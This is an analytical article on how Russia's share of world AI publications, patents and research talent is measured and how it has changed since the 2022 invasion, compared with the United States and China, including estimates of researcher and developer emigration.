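# Russia's share of world AI papers, patents and talent since 2022

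## How a country's share of AI papers and patents is counted

Russia's share of world research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of the world's AI papers, patents and researchers that statisticians credit to Russia. The figure has drawn attention since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Since then, researchers have left the country and sanctions have made advanced chips hard to buy. The usual comparison is with the United States and China, which lead the field.

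Analysts cannot observe a country's research strength directly, so they count its papers, patents and people. For papers they use bibliometrics, which measures research by counting publications and citations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, publications give a long record of research activity, while patents better reflect applied and commercial work. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, add that a patent is an output of research, whereas spending is only an input, and that a patent must by definition describe a technology. Counts of people indicate who is available for future work. Stanford HAI charts the number of AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including Russia.

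None of these counts include secret work, and that omission probably matters more for Russia than for most countries. In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) describe the Ministry of Defence, rather than universities or companies, as the leading force in Russian research on emerging technologies. Russian rules also forbid publishing research with military applications.

### The Country Activity Tracker

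The Country Activity Tracker (CAT) is one public source of national counts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, released it in August 2022 and runs it through a free data platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Users can compare any set of countries in separate views for research, patents and private investment. ETO's *Documentation* for a sister tool, the Research Almanac, warns against using paper counts alone to decide which country is "ahead".

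The tracker's paper counts begin with the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO merges their records and removes duplicates by matching titles, abstracts, references and identifiers. Russia's count leaves out papers in Russian journals that none of the five sources covers. The count could also be too high, because matching works less well when a paper's title or abstract appears in several languages. A paper published in both Russian and English translation could be counted twice.

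Russia's share also depends on how many papers from other countries the sources include. An older methodology page, CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, lists China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database, among the sources. ETO has since lost access to many Chinese journals. Counting fewer Chinese papers lowers the world total, which raises Russia's percentage even if its own count stays the same. Figures from different releases of the tracker therefore do not form a consistent series. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the tracker's data as covering English- and Chinese-language work, but its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) restricts the data to articles with an English title or abstract.

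Next, software picks out the AI papers. Authors who post a paper on arXiv, an open repository of scientific papers, choose subject tags for it, and arXiv's editors correct them. ETO trained four language models on the titles and abstracts of these tagged papers, one each for AI, computer vision, natural language processing and robotics, and ran them over everything else in the corpus from 2010 onwards. A paper counts as AI if any of the four models flags it. Because the models were trained on arXiv papers, they could miss Russian work that uses an older vocabulary, such as that of control theory, though it is hard to say how often this happens. ETO calls the results estimates.

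The models use only English titles and abstracts, so a Russian-language article with an English abstract can count, but one without any English text cannot. This can only lower Russia's figure, and nobody seems to know by how much. Konaev and Dunham searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a since-discontinued database, for the Russian terms for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and found very few papers. They suggest that the database may have left out many of the relevant Russian journals. The problem may persist in OpenAlex, which started from Microsoft Academic Graph, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*.

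An article counts for a country if at least one author, of any nationality, gives an affiliation there, meaning an institution named on the paper. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the example of a professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo, whose earlier papers still count for the United States and whose later ones count for Japan. By the same rule, when a machine-learning researcher moves from Moscow to Belgrade, the old papers still count for Russia but new ones don't, unless the researcher also lists a Russian institute beside the new employer. Papers by a foreigner at a Moscow university count for Russia too. Gaps in the records lower the count, since ETO could find no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus.

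### Patents and the time lag

Inventors often apply to patent the same invention in several countries, so ETO groups all the documents on that invention into a "family" and counts the family once. It credits the family to the office that received the first application, whoever the inventor was. ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker presents the place of first filing as a proxy for the inventor's country. ETO counts a family as a granted patent if at least one of its documents has been approved, and as an application if all of them are pending.

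Under the first-filing rule, a Russian inventor who files first in the United States adds to the American count. Russian law makes this unusual for inventions made inside Russia. Under Article 1395 in FIPS's *Civil Code of the Russian Federation Part Four*, an applicant may file abroad six months after filing with Rospatent, the Russian patent office, or sooner if a check finds no state secrets. The article also lets an applicant skip the separate Russian filing when sending an international or Eurasian application through Rospatent, and the tracker might credit some of those patent families to an international office. The first-filing rule probably fits Russia better than it fits countries without such a law, but it misses inventions that emigrants make abroad, which Article 1395 does not cover.

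Russia's share of patents also depends heavily on Chinese filings. Thomas and Murdick report that subsidies and tax breaks encouraged Chinese companies to file, and that in 2017 only 26% of domestic applications in China led to a grant, compared with 68% of foreign ones. The overall grant rate had reached 45% by 2019, so quality may have been improving. Still, large numbers of weak Chinese applications shrink every other country's share of the world total, so granted patents are the safer basis for comparison.

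Data on both papers and patents arrive late. ETO's rule of thumb is that paper counts for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Patent data take longer, because most offices keep an application confidential for 18 months and some take years more to release their data. In the April 2026 release, Our World in Data carries the tracker's paper counts up to 2024, but its *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) stops at 2021, before the invasion, so it cannot show any effect of the war. A drop in Russia's raw count in recent years may only reflect missing records. Russia's share is less affected, provided that its records arrive about as fast as those from elsewhere.

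### Whole and fractional counting

Many papers have authors in more than one country, and there are two common ways to assign credit for them. Whole counting, which the tracker uses, gives one full credit to each country with at least one author. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the countries in proportion to their number of authors.

Suppose a paper has three authors, two at institutions in Russia and one at an institution in China. Whole counting gives each country one credit, for a total of two credits for one paper. Fractional counting gives Russia 2/3 of a credit and China 1/3. If a third author in Russia is added, the whole counts stay the same, but the fractional counts become 3/4 and 1/4.

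Whole counting favors countries whose researchers write with foreigners. A paper with one Russian author among fifty adds a full paper to Russia's total under whole counting, but only a fiftieth of a paper under fractional counting. If the other forty-nine then publish a similar paper without their Russian colleague, Russia loses a full paper from its whole count and a fiftieth from its fractional count. A fall in Russia's whole count can therefore reflect isolation as much as a decline in research done in Russia.

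A country's percentage share also depends on the denominator. If an analyst divides the country's whole count by the number of papers, the shares of all countries add up to more than 100%. If the analyst divides it by the number of credits, they add up to exactly 100%.

### How far the method moves China's share

Estimates of China's share show how large these effects can be. Stanford HAI puts China's share of AI publications at 17.8% for 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts it at 35.9% for 2025, about twice as high. Both take their papers from OpenAlex.

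| China's share | Year | Counting | Papers of unknown country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 2024 | whole | included in the total | Stanford HAI |
| 29.2% | 2024 | whole | left out | recalculated from Stanford HAI |
| 33.1% | 2024 | fractional | left out | Hung |
| 35.9% | 2025 (provisional) | fractional | left out | Hung |

Most of the gap comes from papers with no assigned country, which made up 39.3% of Stanford HAI's total for 2024. Affiliations go missing when a paper omits the institution, gives its name in a non-standard form or lists a group as its author. Hung's shares add up to 100% across countries, so they include no "unknown" category. Excluding the unknown papers from Stanford HAI's total as well raises China's share from 17.8% to 29.3% (17.8 / 60.7), which closes 11.5 of the 18 percentage points.

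The extra year accounts for another 2.8 points, since Hung's own figure for 2024 is 33.1%. The 2025 figure is provisional because OpenAlex had not yet indexed all of that year's papers.

Several differences in method contribute to the remaining gap of about 4 points. Stanford HAI identifies AI papers within computer science using a classifier that matches titles and abstracts against about 15,000 topics. Hung counts only papers that OpenAlex tags "AI" or "machine learning", so a computer vision paper with neither tag is left out. Stanford HAI also uses whole counting, while Hung uses fractional counting, which favours a country whose authors write mostly with one another. The effect of the classifier cannot be separated from that of the counting rule using the published figures.

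Excluding papers whose country is unknown multiplies every country's share by about 1.65, so the ratio between Russia's share and China's stays the same. This makes ratios between countries more reliable than percentages of the world total. But the ratios still assume that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the known ones. If Russian institutions are harder for the software to recognise than American ones, Russia's real position relative to the United States is somewhat better than the ratio suggests.

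Year-to-year changes need the same caution. Stanford HAI reports that the share of publications with no known country spiked in 2024, and thinks changes in metadata coverage are the likely cause. In such a year, a country's percentage can fall even if its researchers publish as much as before. OpenAlex also fills some gaps by inferring an affiliation from an author's most recent publications, so a researcher who has just left Russia may still count for Russia on a paper that names no institution.

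### Russia's position before the war

Hung follows eleven countries and the European Union, and leaves out countries, including Russia, whose shares are too small to affect the comparison. Konaev and Dunham's study, which CSET published in October 2020, describes Russia before the war in more detail. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph for English-language AI papers from 2010 to 2018 with at least one author at a Russian institution, using an earlier method that was also trained on arXiv data. They found 7,095 papers from 249 institutions.

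Over the same nine years, the United States had 271,464 papers and China had 262,112, or about 38 and 37 for each Russian paper. American researchers published 23 times as many papers as Russian researchers under the heading "artificial intelligence" and 58 times as many in machine learning. China's lead over Russia was widest in computer vision, at 64 to 1. All these figures leave out papers in Russian and Chinese, so they compare the three countries only in internationally read literature.

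Russia published few AI papers, but the yearly number grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, with the most notable jump from 673 in 2014 to 1,003 in 2015. The number of machine learning papers grew nine and a half times. World output also grew, but Stanford HAI's total rose only about two and a half times between 2013 and 2024. Although the databases and years differ, Russia's share of English-language AI papers very likely rose during the 2010s, by less than its paper count.

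Konaev and Dunham attribute the growth partly to the worldwide boom in AI and partly to Russian university policy. The main programme, Project 5-100, gave selected universities federal money to help place five of them among the world's top 100 by 2020, an aim it had not met when they wrote. But from 2013 it led participating universities to concentrate on publishing more papers in internationally indexed journals, and their researchers had more chances to attend foreign conferences and make study visits abroad. More than half of the 20 Russian institutions with the most AI papers took part. The effect went well beyond AI. Konaev and Dunham cite US National Science Foundation figures showing that Russia's share of internationally indexed articles across all of science more than doubled between 2012 and 2018.

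Some of this growth may have come from researchers switching from Russian journals to English-language ones, which added papers to the count without any additional research. It is unclear how common this was, because the databases miss the earlier Russian papers. Konaev and Dunham also mention pressures that held the count down: low spending on research, a shortage of scientists aged 40 to 59, and reviews that papers had to pass before publication abroad.

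Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 made the same kind of count an official target. It called for a significant increase by 2024 in the number of Russian AI articles in leading international journals and in citations to them.

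## Russia's AI papers and patents since 2022, beside the United States and China

The Country Activity Tracker covers the years needed to judge how the war has affected Russia's AI papers. Our World in Data republishes the tracker's yearly counts for 2016 to 2024, but the text of its page has no numbers for Russia, the United States or China, so Russia's yearly figures have to come from another source.

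One such series appears in *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* (2024), a statistical bulletin on AI publications from the Institute for Statistical Studies and Economics of Knowledge (ISSEK) at HSE University in Moscow. In July 2024, ISSEK searched Scopus, a commercial database of scholarly publications, for articles, reviews and conference papers on AI and computer vision, using more than 150 specialised terms. The bulletin does not name its counting rule, but the shares of its top 25 countries add up to about 106%, so it must use whole counting.

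| Year | Russian AI papers | World AI papers | Russia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 386 | 31,866 | 1.21% |
| 2019 | 454 | 43,868 | 1.03% |
| 2020 | 683 | 49,531 | 1.38% |
| 2021 | 679 | 64,894 | 1.05% |
| 2022 | 673 | 75,200 | 0.89% |
| 2023 | 854 | 103,544 | 0.82% |

Russia's count of AI papers barely changed from 2020 to 2022, then rose by 27% in 2023. Its share fell because output in the rest of the world grew faster. World output rose by 38% in 2023 and more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, while Russia's grew by a quarter over the same three years. To keep its 2021 share, Russia would have needed about 1,080 papers in 2023, about 230 more than it published.

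Russia's share of world AI papers was already falling before the invasion. It fell by 0.56 percentage points between 2020 and 2023, including 0.33 points in 2021. But 2020 was an unusual year, when Russia's paper count rose by half. The share had ranged from 1.03% to 1.24% between 2015 and 2019, and in 2023 it was the lowest since 2014. Researchers had probably written many of the 2022 papers before the war, so 2023 is the only year in the series that should show the war's full effect.

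### The gap with the United States and China

ISSEK compares countries over 2021 to 2023 combined, again in Scopus.

| Country | AI papers, 2021–2023 | World share | Papers per Russian paper | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85,216 | 35.0% | 39 | 6.9 |
| India | 45,323 | 18.6% | 21 | 3.6 |
| United States | 33,538 | 13.8% | 15 | 10.8 |
| Russia | 2,206 | 0.91% | 1 | 3.8 |

Russia came 25th, about 100 papers behind Iran and Pakistan. Its papers drew fewer citations than the world average of 6.1.

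For 2010 to 2018, Konaev and Dunham found 38 American and 37 Chinese papers for each Russian one. Compared with those ratios, the American lead over Russia seems to have halved, while China's lead seems about the same. Some of this change may be real, but the two sources define AI very differently. Konaev and Dunham counted 7,095 Russian papers for those nine years, while ISSEK's series has only 1,623. A narrower definition could change the ratios as well as the totals.

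Stanford HAI, which uses OpenAlex and whole counting, also reports a decline in the US share of AI publications, which fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, to 7.3%. The jump in papers with no known country may account for part of that drop. The US share of citations fell less, from 13.0% in 2023 to 12.6% in 2024. Chinese papers received 20.6% of citations.

Stanford HAI also tracks the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the Chinese figure rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI's chart of these papers shows only a selection of ten countries and territories, and Russia is not among them.

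### Papers in leading journals

Russia published 181 more AI papers in 2023 than in 2022, but all of the growth came from less-cited venues. ISSEK counted the Russian AI papers in first-quartile venues, the top 25% by a citation score called CiteScore, and found 54 in 2020, 100 in 2021, 122 in 2022 and 89 in 2023. The first-quartile share of Russian AI papers fell from 18% in 2022 to 10% in 2023.

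The number of Russian papers among the most-cited 1% of their field and year also fell, from 13 in 2022 to 7 in 2023. These numbers are so small that chance could explain the drop.

Official figures are more favourable. The Russian science ministry, Minobrnauki, reported 137 first-quartile AI articles in Scopus for 2023 and 77 in Web of Science, a second commercial database, against a target of 60 (*В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*). For 2024, it reported 165 articles against a target of 90 (*В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*).

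The ministry's Scopus figure for 2023 is about 50% higher than ISSEK's, most likely because the ministry used a broader definition of AI. The ministry also had an interest in a high count because it was reporting on its own programme. In any case, the targets were easy to beat. Even by ISSEK's narrower definition, Russia published 100 first-quartile papers in 2021, more than the target for 2024.

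The ministry also reports that Russia's h-index in AI reached 78 in 2024, against a target of 56. An h-index of 78 means 78 papers have at least 78 citations each. Citations accumulate over many years, so the index would probably keep rising for some time even if Russian researchers stopped publishing.

### The leading AI conferences

Much of the most influential AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals. In September 2026 the Scientometrics Center at HSE University released a study based on Scopus data for 2020 to 2025. It covered ten conferences rated A*, the top class in the ICORE ranking of computer science venues. Ustarov (2026) reported the main results for the Russian television channel Pyaty Kanal in *Россия вошла в тройку стран БРИКС по числу исследований в сфере ИИ*.

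Russian organisations presented 560 papers at the ten conferences over the six years, which received more than 12,300 citations. Russia ranked 20th of 195 countries and third in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, after China and India. Ustarov gives no world total from which to calculate Russia's share of papers.

This ranking is five places higher than Russia's in ISSEK's count of all AI papers. The two counts cover different periods, but a plausible reason for the gap is that some countries that publish more AI papers than Russia, such as Indonesia and Bangladesh, publish relatively few at the most selective conferences.

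Ustarov also reports a citation score of 3.59 for Russia, higher than India's, but doesn't define the score. It can't be the average number of citations per paper, which is about 22 (12,300 citations over 560 papers). It may be adjusted for field and year, with 1 as the world average. If so, 3.59 would be a strong result, but A* conference papers from any country attract far more citations than most AI papers.

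The six-year total includes two full years before the invasion, so it is poor evidence that Russian science can survive sanctions, though Ustarov's article presents the results as proof. Figures from the ministry, Minobrnauki, are a little more informative. It counted 111 Russian papers in 2024 at AI conferences of level "A+" (probably meaning A*), compared with an average of about 93 a year in the HSE study. Unless the ministry used a much longer list of conferences, Russian work at the top venues did not collapse.

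Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, says it produced about 20% of Russia's contribution from 2020 to 2025, citing the HSE study (Skoltech, 2026). That would be roughly 112 of the 560 papers. But Skoltech also claims more than 300 A* publications of its own, which would be over half the national total.

The choice of venues probably explains more of the gap than the slight difference in periods. The A* class contains many more than ten conferences, and Skoltech does not limit the larger figure to the ten in the study. The larger figure also runs into 2026, but Skoltech would have needed nearly 190 papers in about eight months for that to account for the whole gap. The counting rule may differ as well. If "contribution" means fractional credit, a paper that Skoltech wrote with other institutions counts as only part of a paper in the 20% figure but as a full paper in the 300.

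HSE University told reporters that Russia's core strengths in AI research were optimisation and the mathematics of machine learning. According to Ustarov, Russia leads BRICS in formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for sorting objects into concepts by shared properties, and comes second in 23 other topics. Ustarov drew on a newspaper report, Известия's *Технологии речи и компьютерное зрение стали передовыми отраслями ИИ-науки в РФ* (2026), whose headline is about speech technology and computer vision instead.

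ISSEK's wider Scopus count for 2021 to 2023 somewhat supports the claim about speech but barely supports the one about vision. China published 33 papers on audio and speech for each Russian one, compared with 38 on text and 54 on images. But Russia published only 88 speech papers in those three years.

### The fall in Russian publications across all fields

Russian science as a whole has done much worse than Russian AI research. Web of Science lists 6,265 Russian papers for January 2022 and 3,282 for January 2024, a fall of 48%. Two months are weak evidence of a trend because the database adds some papers late, but late additions are unlikely to account for so large a fall.

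Researchers disagree about the cause. Some stress isolation, since foreign partners broke off joint projects and Russians found it harder to travel to conferences or pay journal fees. Zhang and colleagues point instead to domestic factors, because they find that the share of Russian papers with foreign co-authors stayed stable. If lost partnerships were the main cause, joint papers should have fallen faster than purely Russian ones, lowering that share.

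This is a good argument against one form of isolation, but it doesn't rule out others. A Russian team with no foreign members can still struggle to pay a publisher or get a visa. These problems could reduce domestic and joint papers at about the same rate, leaving the share of joint papers unchanged.

The main domestic explanation for the fall is that in 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirements to publish in journals indexed by Web of Science and Scopus. Researchers who had written for those journals mainly to meet the requirements could return to Russian ones. This would reverse the switch to English-language journals that may have inflated the counts in the 2010s, and the number of papers could fall without any loss of research. Changes in which journals Web of Science covers could have the same effect. It is unclear how much of the fall either change explains.

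Judging by official figures, a loss of researchers explains little of it. ISSEK puts the number of researchers in Russia at 338,900 in 2023, only 0.5% fewer than in 2022, though official statistics may miss some who emigrated.

AI offers a rough test of the rule change's effect. The federal AI programme kept its targets for articles in Web of Science and Scopus through 2023 and 2024, so AI researchers still had an official reason to publish there. The number of their papers in Scopus rose in 2023. This fits the domestic explanation, but AI was also growing rapidly everywhere, which could have hidden losses.

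### Co-authors in China and the West

Before the war, Russia's AI researchers worked mainly with colleagues in Western Europe. ISSEK found that the most frequent partners of Moscow's AI authors from 2016 to 2020 were at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, the University of London and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

Papers from CERN's experiments often have very long author lists, so losing CERN as a partner would lower Russia's whole count much more than its fractional count.

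If Russian researchers have replaced Western co-authors with Chinese ones since the invasion, both sides of the dispute over isolation could be right. Russia would have lost older ties while the overall share of its papers with foreign co-authors stayed stable. It is not clear whether this shift has happened in AI.

### Patents

China's lead is far larger in patents than in papers. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, using PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's global database. China received 74.2% of them, the United States 12.1% and Europe 3%. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015.

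American patents received 51.9% of all the citations that later patents made to AI patents, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. These figures cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, including years when the United States held a much larger share of grants, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. But age probably does not explain all of the American lead, because Stanford HAI follows patents for ten years after publication and finds that 19% of American ones remain uncited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

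Stanford HAI gives no separate number of patent grants for Russia. It names Russia only in a chart that compares the technical content of national patent portfolios, not their size.

A chart of patent grants per head shows 15 countries, not including Russia, and the lowest is Switzerland, with 0.21 grants per 100,000 people. If these were the 15 highest rates in the world, Russia, with a population of about 145 million, would have received at most about 300 grants in 2024, or 0.23% of the world total.

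But the chart is more likely a selection of countries than a top 15, so the limit of 300 is unreliable. Stanford HAI does not label it a top 15, and it leaves out Canada, Israel and Taiwan. Taiwan would rank below Switzerland only if it had received fewer than 50 AI patents in 2024. That seems unlikely, since Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

The regional totals give a looser but safer limit. Stanford HAI counts about 13,660 patent grants for the "rest of the world", which excludes China, the United States, Europe and India. Multiplying per-capita rates by population gives about 7,400 of these for South Korea, 5,300 for Japan and 200 for Singapore and Australia combined, leaving roughly 750 for all the other countries in the group.

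Stanford HAI may count Russia as part of Europe instead. Europe received about 3,890 grants, of which the nine European countries in the chart account for some 2,200, leaving about 1,700. Whichever group Russia belongs to, it had at most around 1,700 grants, or 1.3% of the world total. The true figure is probably much lower, because the 1,700 must also include grants to Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland. Even if Russia received all 1,700, the United States received at least nine times as many AI patents in 2024, and China more than fifty times as many.

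## Researchers and developers who left Russia

Official statistics may miss researchers who emigrate, so analysts look for signs of moves in the affiliations on papers, researchers' online profiles and software developers' pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each source covers only some of the people who left.

### How analysts detect a move

Most studies track emigration through the affiliations listed on papers. If a researcher publishes from Moscow in 2021 and from Berlin in 2023, the analyst infers a move. This works only for people who publish both before and after leaving, so it misses most students and anyone who joins a company that keeps its research private. Subbotin and Aref (2020), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, found that 49% of authors who had published from Russia had only one paper, which is too few to show a move. Moves also show up late in the data, because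 a paper may appear a year or more after its author has left. Re: Russia (2024), a political and economic analysis website, expected the full scale of the wartime loss of talent to become clear only after a few years.

ORCID is an international registry in which researchers list their employers under a personal identifier. It can show a move before the first paper from the new job appears, but people typically take six to 12 months to update their records, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024). Even at HSE University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, two of the better-covered universities, only 20% to 30% of staff have a record. Russian universities also created many accounts in bulk, and some of the owners may never update them.

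GitHub profiles have a free-text location field that developers can update the day they move. The profiles cover people in industry who never publish papers, but not those who work only on private code. Nobody checks the entries, so a freelancer in Moscow might list another country to avoid losing clients who are wary of sanctions.

### Circulation before the war

Subbotin and Aref provide the best baseline. They used Scopus to follow about 659,000 authors who published from Russia between 1996 and April 2020. For each year, they assigned each author to the country that appeared most often on that year's papers, and they counted a change of country as a move. A single paper from a visit abroad therefore did not count if the author published more from home that year.

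In 2000, 21.4 of every 1,000 researchers left Russia and 12.7 arrived, a net loss of 8.7. The balance improved to a net gain of 1.6 per 1,000 in 2014, then fell to a net loss of 1.5 in 2018. Subbotin and Aref therefore describe the later years as circulation rather than brain drain. *Миграция российских исследователей* (Guskov, Selivanova and Kosyakov, 2021) reached a similar result with Scopus data for 2000 to 2019 and dated the change to 2015.

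Equal numbers of researchers left and entered Russia, but in the physical sciences, which include computer science, emigrants averaged 53 citations a year and immigrants 29. Citations varied very widely within both groups.

Computer science also lost more researchers than it gained over the whole period. Emigrants and people passing through Russia outnumbered immigrants and returnees by 12.7% of the field's mobile researchers. The loss was a much smaller share of all Russia's computer scientists, since only about one author in 20 across all fields moved between countries. Subbotin and Aref attribute such losses partly to the large outflow of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

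### Published researchers since 2022

Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, found that Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. This is roughly five times the net loss that Subbotin and Aref found for 2018 and close to their figure for 2000. The comparison is fairly sound because both studies use Scopus data and define a move in much the same way, though they may define an active researcher differently.

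Physics and astronomy, computer science and mathematics were among the worst-hit fields. Germany, the United States and Switzerland took most of the emigrants, while Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan became more important destinations. Lovakov found no significant increase in moves to China or India.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used OpenAlex instead and collected records of 887,624 scholars linked to Russia between 2000 and 2023. Its estimates of departures cover far fewer people, because they include only scholars who had published from Russia before 2014 and published again in 2014 or later. This excludes everyone who started publishing after 2013, probably including much of Russia's AI workforce, since the field grew quickly there in the 2010s.

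Ding counts a departure only when a scholar's papers for a whole year name no Russian institution. A scholar who takes a post in Berlin but keeps one in Moscow still counts as in Russia. In 2023, about 19,500 scholars listed institutions both in Russia and abroad, so the rule could miss many people who have physically left. One of Ding's formulas is stricter and allows no Russian affiliation on any paper from 2014 onwards. Taken literally, it would exclude someone who published from Moscow in 2018 and left in 2022, so the yearly counts probably follow the looser rule.

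Ding estimated the effect of the war using an interrupted time series, which fits a straight line to the yearly number of departures and lets the line jump and change slope at chosen dates, here 2014 and 2022. For Russia in 2022, Ding estimated an immediate jump of 3,294 departures, after which the yearly number grew by 2,929 more each year than before.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Only two years of data follow the invasion, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The estimates also conflict with Ding's own count. The model applies the extra slope once in 2022 and twice in 2023, which would put 2023 departures about 9,150 above the earlier trend (3,294 + 2 × 2,929). But Ding reports only a little over 5,500 departures in total that year.

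The counting rule may also exaggerate the recent rise. Ding leaves out scholars who came back before the end of 2023. Someone who left in 2015 had eight years to return and drop out of the count, compared with almost no time for someone who left in 2023. Departures would appear to rise towards the end of the series even if the true rate stayed constant. Ding finds an increase from about 2020 and suggests that some scholars anticipated the war, but the counting rule could explain part of the increase.

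Ding also found that the number of scholars publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. Recorded departures account for only a small part of that fall. Many of the others may have stopped publishing, or moved to Russian journals that OpenAlex covers poorly. Among those who stayed, Western and Northern Europe's share of international collaborations fell from 35% in 2021 to 30% in 2023, while the share of East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, reached 12.6%, up from 5.5% in 2013.

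Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian news outlet in exile, used ORCID records to estimate that at least 2,500 scientists had left Russia by late 2023. It found about 600 moves directly in the records, raised that figure to 1,600 to allow for late updates, and added 900 people with indirect signs of leaving, such as a new country without a new employer. About 130,000 scientists at Russian institutions had ORCID records, so 2,500 departures would be 1.9% of them in under two years. That rate is close to Lovakov's, but it depends on the outlet's adjustments. Its earlier article, *The great Russian brain drain* (2023), compared university staff lists from before and after the invasion and found at least 270 departures.

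By contrast, ISSEK cites Russian state statistics service data showing a net inflow of 188 people with research degrees in 2022 and 324 in 2023. These figures include people who do no research, and they could miss emigrants who never cancelled their registration in Russia.

ISSEK also reports that the number of Russian author profiles in Web of Science journals with an impact factor, a measure of citations, rose from 74,116 in 2022 to 96,428 in 2023. This 30% rise is too large to come from new researchers alone, and most of it was in the least-cited quarter of journals. A more likely cause is a change to the list of journals with an impact factor. One person can also have several profiles if journals spell their name differently.

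### Software developers and IT workers

*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracked 15,543 developers who listed a location in Russia in February 2021 and had made at least 100 code contributions to public projects over the previous two years. By June 2022, 7.4% of them listed a new country. By November, after Russia had begun to mobilise reservists, 11.1% did, or about 1,700 people. In ten other countries in the region, 2.8% of developers had moved by then. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is a better estimate of the war's effect than 11.1%, since some of the developers in Russia would have moved anyway.

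Another 13.2% of the Russian developers had removed their location or made it unusable, compared with 2.4% in the other countries. Some had probably left Russia, while others may have wanted to hide that they were still there. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* includes this group in its headline figure of one in four developers, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

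The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 contributions in 2019 and 2020 compared with 301. They also had more collaborators, and 43% had worked on projects with developers abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. Wachs found that removing them from the network of Russian collaborations broke it up far more than removing the same number of developers at random. The United States was the most common destination, with 12% of those who left, followed by Germany with 9% and Georgia with 7%.

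The best-known figure for all IT workers comes from the Russian government, which has an interest in playing down its losses. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, up to 10% of the workforce, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies (Interfax, *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022*, 2022). In The Bell's *IT exodus*, a source close to the ministry broke the figure down into 35,000 departures in the spring and another 70,000 to 80,000 after mobilisation in September.

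The ministry did not say how it reached its total, but it had data that outside researchers lack. Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022) reported in May that mobile operators had given the ministry an analysis of the SIM cards of people who left and returned. If the 80% figure was right, most of the emigrants were still contributing to Russian companies at the end of 2022. That share may since have fallen, because some employers, including the internet company Yandex, were planning to limit remote work.

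### Why the figures cannot be added

| Source | People covered | What counts as leaving | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovakov | Active authors in Scopus | Change of main country, net of arrivals | 2022–2024 | About 0.8% a year |
| Ding | Authors who published from Russia before 2014 | No Russian affiliation for a year and no later return | 2023 | Over 5,500 |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | Scientists with ORCID records | New employer abroad, plus adjustments | 2022–2023 | At least 2,500 |
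| Wachs | Active GitHub developers | New country in profile | February 2021–November 2022 | 11.1% |
| Digital ministry | IT specialists | Still abroad in December | 2022 | About 100,000 |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once. A machine-learning engineer with published papers, an ORCID record and a GitHub page would appear in all five. Lovakov's figure is also the net of arrivals and departures, while the others ignore arrivals. The ministry's 10% and Wachs's 11.1% are similar but describe different groups, and active open-source developers probably find it easier to get work abroad than the average employee of an IT company.

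Ukrainian state claims need as much caution as Russian ones. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Scientists Are Fleeing russia Like in the 1990s* (2025) puts Russia's losses at about 1% of its scientists a year and at over 60,000 researchers in six years. Both figures could be true only if Russia had about a million scientists, three times the official number of researchers.

### How many came back

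In April 2024 the digital ministry said that two-thirds of the tech workers who left had returned, which would be about 66,000 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences has also said that scholars are returning in large numbers. Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, contrasts this claim with research from HSE University. Lovakov's figures do not support the president's claim either, because they show a loss through 2024 even after subtracting people who came back, though some recent returns may not yet have appeared in papers.

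The OutRush project, run by three researchers at European and American universities, surveyed 8,500 Russian emigrants in more than 100 countries. Mironenko reports in *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* that only 8% of those who had left since the invasion went back to Russia between summer 2023 and summer 2024. Another 21% moved to a different foreign country. Other estimates of return range from 15% to 45%.

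Much of the disagreement may come from timing. Anyone who left in March 2022 and went home that summer returned before the OutRush period began, but would count in an estimate of all returns since the invasion. People who go home may also be less willing to answer a survey of emigrants. The 8% is therefore best read as a yearly rate among people who had already settled abroad. The ministry's figure of two-thirds is still well above the highest of the other estimates.

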